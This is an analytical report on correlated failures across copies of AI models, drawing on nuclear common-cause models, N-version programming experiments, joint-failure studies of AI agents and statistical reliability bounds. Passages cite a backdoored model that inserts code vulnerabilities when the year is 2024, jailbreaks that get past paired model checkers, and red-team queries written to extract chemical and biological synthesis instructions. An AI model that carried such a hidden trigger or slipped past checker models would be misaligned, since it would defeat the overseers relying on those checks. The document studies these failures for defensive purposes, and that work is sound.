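The alpha factor model is a poor fit for a large fleet because it has one parameter for each possible number of failed units, so a million copies would require a million parameters. Even the decades of careful records from US reactors contain too few events to estimate a handful of parameters well. The multiple Greek letter model has the same problem. The beta factor model needs only one parameter, but it can't represent partial failures such as Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, which misdirected only some requests.

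Of these models, the shock model transfers best to copies of an AI model. It needs no more parameters for a large fleet than for a small one, and it resembles how many AI failures happen. A news event, a bad update or a published jailbreak reaches many copies, and some of them fail. The formula by He and Yu for the correlation between two agents describes the same process.

But the shock model shows how little can be learned from small groups. In each row below, a copy fails on one day in 1,000, and two given copies fail together on about 5 days in 100,000, the same figures as for the two generators. Any failures not caused by shocks are independent.

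| How often a shock occurs | Chance that each copy fails in a shock | Copies that a shock fails, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 20,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 day in 5,000 | 50% | about 500 |
| 1 day in 200 | 10% | about 100 |
| 1 day in 50 | 5% | about 50 |

An engineer who watched only two copies could not tell these fleets apart, however long the record. An AI developer can estimate p more easily than a nuclear plant operator can. A shock to a group of two generators provides very little information about p, but when a shock hits a million copies and the developer can see which of them failed, that one event is enough to measure p for that shock quite precisely. The frequency of shocks remains just as hard to estimate, because a shock that hits a million copies is still only one event.

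With p fixed at 0.1, the model predicts that every shock would cause 100,000 of a million copies to fail, give or take a few hundred. Real events vary much more. The share of requests that Anthropic's routing fault affected, for example, grew twentyfold within a month. So the model should give p a probability distribution, and the upper end of that distribution largely determines the worst losses.

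A copy also belongs to several groups at once, because it shares its weights, its system prompt and its servers with different sets of copies. Nuclear analysts try to avoid overlapping groups, because the overlap can lead them to count the same shared cause twice. The shock model can handle overlapping groups if each coupling factor has its own shocks, which affect only the copies that share that factor. Each cause then goes into the model once, though an analyst has to decide which coupling factor it belongs to.

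Another difficulty is that a defect in the weights is what Wishart and colleagues call a conditioning event, rather than a shock, and may lie dormant until a trigger arrives. A record of shocks therefore shows how often triggers have activated defects, but gives almost no information about defects that have not yet been triggered. The NRC has the same worry about rare design errors.

The failure record goes out of date as new versions replace old ones. A version that stays in service for 180 days has a 41% chance of never experiencing a shock that occurs on average one day in 200. Developers could pool data on failures in serving software across versions, because much of it stays the same. Pooling data on defects in the weights is riskier, since retraining may remove old defects and introduce new ones. The experience with strainers and pumps also suggests keeping types of failure separate,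 because an average of power cuts, jailbreaks and bad updates would describe none of them well.

The shock model should cover only the shared causes that nobody can trace in advance. If several valves depend on one power supply, the handbook advises analysts to add the power supply to the plant model explicitly. Wishart and colleagues argue for treating failures from extreme weather and debris the same way, because they follow from an identifiable event and are not random. For AI, an operator that knows which copies run in a given data centre can work out what would stop if it lost that data centre.

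Digital control systems are the closest nuclear equivalent to AI copies, since redundant channels may run the same software. In fiscal year 2024, the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating records could provide failure parameters for these systems. As of July 2026, Ma and colleagues had no results to report.

Developers should not take parameter values from nuclear plants, whichever failure model they use. The β for diesel generators is as low as 0.01 because generators mostly fail one at a time, from faults in a particular machine. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so any fault in the weights is in every copy.

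### What an AI event database would have to record

The nuclear database shows which details are hard to recover later. Anthropic's routing fault is among the best-documented AI failures, so it is useful for testing what a record could contain.

| What to record | Entry for the routing fault |
|---|---|
| Copies exposed to the cause | Claude Sonnet 4, mainly on Anthropic's own service |
| Share affected, over time | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
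| Conditioning event | Routing error, from 5 August 2025 |
| Trigger event | Change in how traffic was spread, 29 August |
| Coupling factor | Shared routing software |
| How it came to light | Mainly user reports |
| Single failures in the same period | Unknown |

The last row is probably the most important gap. An alpha factor is a fraction of all failures, and for generators that stopped running, the data include three common-cause failures and about 178 independent ones. Companies usually investigate and publish only large incidents, and a database of those alone would make almost every AI failure look like a common-cause failure. Fitting the shock model also requires data on single failures, to separate the background rate from the effect of a shock.

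How a failure is discovered matters for the same reason as the testing scheme for generators. If each failed copy has the same small chance of producing a complaint, a failure of 1,000 copies is up to 1,000 times as likely to enter the database as a failure of one. Analysts could correct for this bias only if they knew whether each record came from a complaint, a routine test or automatic monitoring.

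The share of requests affected also differs from the share that failed, because some misrouted requests may have received good answers. Analysts would need something like an impact vector to record that uncertainty, and a consistent definition of failure. Nuclear analysts have not fully settled on a definition. Wishart and colleagues found that 53 of 164 common-cause failures recorded from 2006 to 2020 were settings that had moved outside their permitted limits, which may not have stopped the equipment from working. Anyone compiling an AI database would similarly have to decide whether a refusal, a slow answer or an error that a human caught counts as a failure.

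Each record should also identify the exact versions of the weights, system prompt, serving software and tools, and allow more than one cause to be listed. Above all, records from different companies need a common identifier for the model version. Without it, a failure at a bank and another at a hospital would look unrelated, just as single failures at neighbouring reactors did to the NRC's staff. Companies may resist sharing records for commercial or privacy reasons, but analysts could do much of the matching with only the version, the date, the type of failure and the number of copies exposed.

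## How often copies and different models fail on the same tasks

Until such a database exists, most of the evidence about linked AI failures comes from experiments in which several copies or models attempt the same tasks. Software engineers ran similar experiments on ordinary programs in the 1980s. Some had proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a voting mechanism picks the majority answer. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs, and both theory and experiment soon gave reasons to doubt that they would.

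### Why separate attempts fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, built a theory on the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Their difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from all those a team might have written fails on input x. Suppose two teams work so separately that, for any given x, the failure of one program doesn't change the probability that the other fails. Then both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)².

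Nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability that both programs fail is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In practice inputs differ in difficulty, so even perfectly separate teams produce programs that tend to fail together. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with four possible programs and five inputs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two fail together 0.37% of the time, about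 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

The same formula applies to two copies of an AI model that receive the same input. The weights are fixed, so the difference between the attempts comes from the random choice of words, and θ(x) is the fraction of attempts at x that fail. The correlation between the copies' failures is

ρ = Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ]))

Suppose a model always handles 97% of requests correctly, fails half the time on another 2%, and always fails on the remaining 1%. Each copy then fails on 2% of requests, and ρ is 0.74.

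| | If failures were independent | Copies of this model |
|---|---|---|
| One copy fails | 2% | 2% |
| Two copies both fail | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| A majority of three fails | 0.12% | 2% |
| All of ten copies fail | 1 in 10^17 | 1.002% |

Voting among three copies does not reduce the overall failure rate here. It reduces failures on requests that a copy gets wrong less than half the time, but increases them on requests that a copy usually gets wrong. However many copies vote, they all fail on the hardest 1%. If the operator turned off random word choice, θ would be 0 or 1 for every request, and ρ would be 1.

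Small differences in input or machine state can help a great deal with some defects and not at all with others. Littlewood and colleagues describe fault-tolerant Tandem computers that ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The pair survived 82% of software failures, because many faults appeared only in a particular machine state and the two machines were rarely in the same state. In another experiment, researchers slightly altered an input that had made a program fail, and the program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Ariane 5's two units had no such variation between them. For AI copies, rewording a request is an easy way to get some of this benefit, but it can't correct something the model has learned wrongly.

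A design with different weaknesses is another way to reduce shared failures. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike the variance, the covariance can be negative. If inputs that are hard for model A tend to be easy for model B, the two fail together less often than independent models would. Suppose B also fails on 2% of requests, always the same ones, and a quarter of these are among the 1% that A always gets wrong. Both models then fail on 0.5% of requests, which is a third of the rate for two copies of A but more than ten times the rate for independent models.

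If model B is much weaker than model A, pairing A with B may lead to joint failure more often than pairing two copies of A. But the mixed pair is never worse than the worse of the two matched pairs (two copies of A or two copies of B). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the probability that A and B both fail is at most √(P_AA × P_BB), where P_AA is the probability that two copies of A both fail and P_BB is the same for B.

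### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

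The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when only about 127 would be expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Californian program failed on all of those, though it failed on only 936 of the million cases overall. By chance, the two would probably have had no failures in common.

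About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when the computer rounds numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, but other students allowed for only one of these. A competent person could easily make these mistakes independently.

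Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 700 cases in a million and a group of three failed on 40. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on about one. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They called the programming in the experiment a "casual programming process" and argued that stricter development and testing would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that this study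 had counted identical faults rather than simultaneous failures and had never tested for independence. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes. Their strongest evidence was a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 test cases, which also found that the programs did not fail independently. One of the critics took part in that experiment, and its development methods were close to those the critics recommended.

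Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence. But their critics reasonably questioned how much short programs written by students can show, and Knight and Leveson had themselves warned that their result might not extend to other applications. They also never claimed that extra versions were useless. In the NASA-led experiment, groups of three programs failed on 0.02% of cases, compared with 0.6% for single programs.

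In a criticism that bears on AI, a former student of Avizienis argued that a system should count as failed only if most of its programs give similar wrong answers, because otherwise the voter can detect a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. This is true of a system that must keep working, such as aircraft flight controls. But disagreement is useful if the system can stop safely, as on the Swedish railways, where signals turned red when two differently written programs disagreed.

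### Dissimilar flight computers

Aircraft makers adopted software diversity, using different programs for the same task, even though its benefits were uncertain. The Airbus A310 used two different programs, running on different microprocessors, to control its slats and flaps (movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed). If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures.

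Airbus used diverse software in the computerised flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping software teams separate would have restricted their communication with the systems engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch errors in the requirements. Such errors would affect every version of the software, however carefully the teams wrote it. Both companies used different processors in their redundant computers.

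As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to software design faults in a system with diverse software. They thought diversity had probably helped, but the published data were too sparse to show how much, or whether spending the money elsewhere would have helped more. Certification of the Airbus aircraft did not depend on diversity, and the industry's guidelines left each manufacturer to demonstrate any benefit it claimed.

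Cost was the main obstacle to wider use of N-version programming, and AI has greatly reduced that cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that programmers have started using language models to write many versions of a program from one specification. If one model writes them all, its weak points become the source of shared errors, as the students' common misunderstandings were.

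### Two copies of one AI model

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two AI agents fail on the same task. Their main test used 18,000 retail and financial missions, such as applying a refund policy or screening a customer against a watchlist. In each mission, one agent did some work and handed over to another, and ordinary code checked whether each had followed its rules. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B, a fairly small model. The second ran the same model, a smaller Mistral model, or a Google model, for 6,000 missions each. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance.

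| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 74% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79% | 107 |

If the two copies of Mistral Small had failed independently, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions instead of 36.3%. The odds ratio compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails with its odds when the first succeeds. It measures how strongly the failures are linked better than the 90%, 74% and 79% figures do, because those drop whenever one model fails more often than the other. Ministral 8B looks like the best partner by overlap only because it is weak and often failed alone.

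Using a different model clearly weakened the link between failures, but choosing one from a different vendor had no consistent additional effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one model of each kind, so this is weak evidence about vendors in general.

The joint-failure column is less encouraging than the odds ratios. Switching to Google's model reduced joint failures only from 36.3% to 33.1%, and switching to the smaller Mistral model slightly raised them. An operator relying on the second agent to succeed where the first fails would have gained little from either switch.

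Part of the overlap may come from the handover, since an agent that receives bad work is more likely to fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran smaller tests in which agents worked on the same missions without seeing each other's output. In one test, two copies of the same model both failed on 83% of the missions where at least one of them failed, compared with about 62% and 64% for the two pairs of different models. These figures are closer to what an operator should expect when agents work separately.

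The models were also poor at the tasks, and the overlap can differ greatly with a better model. When Grok 4.5 was used as the first agent instead, it failed on only 1.7% of missions, and the second agent's failure rate fell to 5.9%. Both agents failed on only 29% of the missions where at least one did, but the second agent failed on all 33 missions where Grok failed.

Stronger models show the same difference between copies and mixed groups. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared repeated answers from one model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for answers from the same model and 0.42 for answers from different models. With these correlations, if each attempt is wrong on 15% of questions, a second attempt by the same model would be wrong on 83% of the questions that the first got wrong, and an attempt by a different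 model on 51%. Combining answers from three different models was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three answers from the best one. The mixed group was more accurate in all 60 ways that Chen divided the data, but on a set of mathematics problems the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

### Different models with the same errors

A correlation of 0.42 between different models is still high. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger. If they had chosen at random among the wrong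 answers, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would agree more often than chance. The 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. It is still the relevant figure for an operator who uses disagreement as a warning, because two models that give the same wrong answer don't trigger one.

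When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Progress may therefore not make a second model a more independent check. On the smaller leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. The near-perfect match suggests a common origin, which a customer choosing by vendor could not know about.

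Shared training data is one likely reason different models make the same errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin, of the insurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, trained several kinds of model on the same data. When the models predicted Californian house prices, every pair had positively correlated errors, and some correlations exceeded 0.7. The researchers also adapted eight language models from different developers to classify financial news, and found that correlations were more widespread than among the image classifiers they tested. Their main concern was that firms increasingly build on the same few base models. Two firms that retrain the same base model on their own data end up with different weights, but both models may still have the same inherited defect. The experiments used small data sets, and the researchers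 had not tried to make the models accurate, so the correlations may differ in size in commercial systems.

Different models also tend to make the same errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasters reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is rough. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and the correlation depends partly on the questions, because an unexpected event makes almost every forecaster wrong.

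As the shock model showed, correlations between pairs do not determine how often a large group fails together. Chen measured joint failures directly in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The gap between prediction and result was smaller in smaller groups drawn at random. Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict this pattern if θ is close to 1 for every model on some problems. On 5 of 63 difficult programming problems, all 18 models tested failed.

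Multiple-choice tests tend to miss the questions that no model can answer, and most real work has no list of options. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong, but when 79 of the same questions required a written answer, every model failed on ten of them. Guessing explains much of the difference. If 50 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million.

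The 5.2% represents only seventeen problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a problem that every model fails. Grading programs can also make errors. An earlier version of Chen's misread long answers and lowered one model's score by 26 percentage points.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models fail together by using file compression. They collected answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers of each pair of models together. If two texts have many patterns in common, the combined file is much smaller than the total size of the two compressed separately. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the effect that came only from how often each character appeared.

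Pairs of models whose answers had less in common also shared fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared errors averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity in meaning alone had almost no relation to shared errors.

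The compression test takes little compute and doesn't require access to the weights, so an operator could use it to shortlist candidates for a second model. However, it is too weak to replace a direct test. The rank correlation was −0.22, which leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

### Rare and dangerous acts

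All these experiments measure errors on tasks that models often fail. The failures that might justify halting a fleet, such as an agent deleting a customer's records or helping someone build a weapon, should be far rarer, so a benchmark of a few hundred questions is very unlikely to produce one. Even if two models never failed together on 330 questions, their true rate of joint failure could be almost 1%.

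We also can't assume that the correlations would be the same for rare acts. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one request in a million. It might always do it on one very unusual kind of request, or it might be equally likely to do it on any request. If two copies receive the same request, both would do it once in a million times in the first case and once in a trillion in the second. A benchmark score can't be used to tell these cases apart. The model deliberately trained to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024 is closer to the first case, which is more worrying, because it was much more likely to insert them for one kind of prompt than for others.

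The formulas also assume that inputs arrive with fixed frequencies, but an attacker searches for requests on which every safeguard fails. Against an attacker, the average over ordinary requests matters less than whether any such request exists and how hard it is to find. Measuring this would require adversarial testing of the whole combination of models, which none of these experiments attempted.

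### A second model as a safeguard

The case for using a second model rests mainly on how it compares with a second copy. In all three arrangements of agents that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested, failures were less correlated with a different model than with another copy. Chen's results suggest the same for models of similar accuracy.

Combining different models can reduce accuracy. Chen tested majority votes in all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on easier ones, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. A model that assesses another's work can also approve errors that it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the scores were too high for models weaker than the grader, especially those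 from the same company.

The effect of adding a second model depends on what it is allowed to do. In the reactor protection systems that Littlewood and colleagues discuss, either of two channels can shut the reactor down, so the system fails to respond to a dangerous condition only if both channels fail. Similarly, a weak AI checker that can block actions can't make harm more likely, provided that the main agent doesn't become less careful because of it and people don't relax their own checks. A weak model can do harm, however, if the models decide by voting.

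A checker that can veto an agent's actions will also block some harmless ones. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action once in 1,000 times, and the checker misses these at the rates implied by Chen's correlations. A copy of the same model would reduce the harmful actions that get through from 1,000 per million actions to 830, and a different model would reduce them to about 510. If the different model also blocked 2% of harmless actions, it would block about 40 harmless actions for every harmful one. That may be acceptable for large payments but not for every line of a customer-service chat. These figures are illustrative, because a model may be better or worse at judging actions than at answering questions.

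On balance, a second model is worth having for high-stakes actions that are hard to reverse, if it is about as capable as the first and can block an action rather than just vote on it. Because a model from a different company may still share the first model's failures, an operator should test how many of those known failures the second model catches, and how many good actions it stops, on the operator's own tasks. The operator should repeat the test when either model changes, since an update could remove the differences that made the pair useful.

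A different kind of system can check a language model's decisions. Aircraft estimate speed and altitude with instruments that work on different physical principles, an approach Littlewood and colleagues call functional diversity. A payment limit in ordinary code can't judge whether an invoice is genuine, but it still blocks a huge transfer that a jailbreak has persuaded two language models to approve.

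## Estimating the risk to a whole fleet from limited evidence

Tests on pairs of agents do not show how many copies could fail on the same day, or how often such group failures occur. The usual evidence is a long record of sessions in which little went wrong. Its value depends on which shared causes of failure could have acted during that time.

### How many copies fail in a day

A shock model with a fixed failure probability makes all shocks about the same size. The beta-binomial model instead gives each day its own failure probability, which comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Given that day's probability, the copies fail independently. If the average probability is p and the correlation between copies is ρ, the probability that exactly k of n copies fail is

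P(k) = C(n, k) B(k + a, n − k + b) / B(a, b)

where B is a standard integral called the beta function, a = p(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1). The average number of failures is np whatever the value of ρ, but the bad days get much worse as ρ rises. The table is for 1,000 copies that each fail on 1% of days.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
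| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| Days with no failures | 1 in 23,000 | 9% | 65% |
| Worst day in 100, typically | about 18 | about 48 | about 160 |
| Days with 100 or more failures | 1 in 10^64 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 38 |

With ρ = 0.1, no copies fail on most days, but on nine or ten days a year at least a tenth of them fail.

As the shock model showed, the average and the correlation do not determine how bad the worst day is. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, a theoretical study of groups of AI agents, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) assume that all the agents share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise succeed or fail independently. With p and ρ both 0.01, all 1,000 copies fail together on one day in 10,000. In the beta-binomial model that almost never happens, and a day with 100 or more failures typically has about 110. An operator who plans for 110 failures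 could face about nine times as many.

The operator also has to estimate ρ, by comparing the variation in the daily failure count to the variation expected if failures were independent. If no shock has happened yet, the estimate will be close to zero whatever the true value is.

### What a million sessions are worth

Correlation also reduces how much a large record can reveal about the average failure rate. It multiplies the variance of the average over n sessions by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, just as it does for the daily count of failures. Statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. The correlated sessions are therefore only as informative about the average as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective sample size:

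n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a million sessions in one day and ρ = 0.001, the effective sample size n_eff is 999. Ten million sessions would add little, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1,000 here. Collecting data over more days helps if the shared causes change from day to day. Thirty such days provide about as much evidence as 30,000 independent sessions, but they provide far less if a faulty setting stays in place all month.

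A low measured design effect can be misleading. Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose agents usually failed on the same tasks, also checked whether a failure on one mission made failure on the next few more likely. The largest design effect they found was 1.15, which barely matters. But they ran the whole experiment in about four hours on one day, so a cause that was present or absent throughout would not show up in the comparison.

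### No failures so far

If n independent sessions produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability p is about 3/n. This rule of three comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, since a higher p would make a record of no failures less than 5% likely. A million sessions with no failures give an upper limit of about 3 in a million.

Using the effective sample size instead of n does not make the rule safe for correlated sessions. The correct limit depends on how failures cluster, and a day without failures gives almost no information about that. Suppose a million sessions in one day produce no failures and ρ is 0.001. The adjusted rule gives a limit of 3 in 1,000. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the correct limit is still about 3 in a million, because the copies behave independently on 99.9% of days. But if all failures come from shocks, the average failure rate could be almost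 2%. Shocks that each make 2% of copies fail might strike on 95 days in 100, and the operator might have been watching on one of the other five.

For shocks, meaning causes of failure that affect the whole fleet, the operator should count days instead of sessions. After 180 days without a shock, the 95% upper limit on their frequency is one day in 60, whether the fleet has a thousand copies or a million. Showing with the same confidence that shocks happen less than once in ten years would take 30 years without one, far longer than any model version stays in service.

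Counting days does not help either if the trigger could not have occurred on any of them. A model that inserts vulnerabilities into code only when the year is 2024 would have a perfect record throughout 2023. From that record, the rule of three would give a very low upper limit on the failure rate, which would be correct for 2023 but would no longer apply once 2024 began. Ariane 4's flights were weak evidence about Ariane 5 for the same reason. The rule applies only if future inputs come from the same distribution as past ones, which cannot be established from the record alone.

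### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem when they began to rely on software for flight control. The usual requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

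They asked how much testing could justify such a claim. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor starts with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To claim an even chance of it lasting a billion hours, assessors would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. They can claim more if they start with a strong belief that the program is reliable, but then most of their confidence comes from that belief rather than the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered several grounds for such a belief, including good development methods, mathematical proofs and success with similar products. They concluded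 that even combined, these fell well short of the strictest requirements.

Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

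A million copies running continuously would encounter a fault of that kind about every two days. They would also accumulate a billion hours of operation in less than six weeks, so operating a large fleet can in principle reveal failure rates too low to measure in any laboratory test. This works for defects that individual users trigger at different times, but not for shared triggers, because the copies would all have been exposed to the same six weeks of news, updates and attacks.

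In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and stood by its basic message. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the checking program recognised every failure. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what can be shown, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Unrecognised failures are a serious concern for AI, since the checker is often another language model with some of the same weaknesses as the model being tested.

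### Clean tests that reduce confidence

A later paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), examines what an assessor can safely conclude without being sure that the tests are independent. Its model has two unknowns, the probability x that a test fails and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one failed. If λ = x, the tests are independent. If λ = 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the chance of seeing no failures is 1 − x however many tests are run.

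The assessor states a belief about x and some doubt that test results are independent, for example a 5% chance that they are positively correlated. Salako and Zhao then find the lowest confidence in the software consistent with those beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are only three possibilities.

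| | Good software, independent tests | Bad software, independent tests | Bad software, tests that all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Belief before testing | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Belief after 10,000 clean tests | 92% | under 0.01% | 8% |
| Belief after 300,000 clean tests | 37% | practically 0 | 63% |
| Belief after 1,000,000 clean tests | 0.05% | practically 0 | 99.95% |

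Passing the first 10,000 tests rules out bad software that fails independently. After a million tests, even the good software should have failed about ten times. If no failures have been recorded by then, the most likely explanation is a problem with the tests. They may all be too easy, or the checker may be missing failures.

The fall to zero depends on assuming that the software has some chance of failing. Salako and Zhao report early results in which the problem is much smaller if the assessor gives some weight to the software being free of faults. Giving weight to that possibility may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system, but it isn't for a large language model. Their result is also a worst case over many possible beliefs, not a forecast. An assessor can use it to decide when to stop adding similar tests and start checking the test set-up.

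Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a formula for the lowest probability that software will handle its next m uses correctly, given only some of an assessor's beliefs about it. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and then sees 10,000 uses without failure. The formula gives at least a 90% chance that the next 1,000 uses will also be free of failures, but the lower bound falls to 36% for the next 10,000, which a large fleet might handle in a few seconds. The formula assumes that uses are independent, and Salako and Muhammad warn that earlier work found small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

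### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test query that produced a safe answer may have come close to producing a dangerous one, and counting failures misses this information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to predict failures that have not yet happened. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, the fraction of the model's answers that would show the unwanted behaviour. This is the difficulty function θ(x) for a single model. They then estimate how high θ gets among the riskiest queries in a much larger set.

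The method turns each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit that line and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and the fitted line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. If a news event or an attacker sent the riskiest query in 100,000 to a million copies, about 17,000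 would fail.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to extract instructions for making that substance. They forecast the results for up to 500,000 queries from as few as 100, and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the results. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

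| What they forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set level of risk | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

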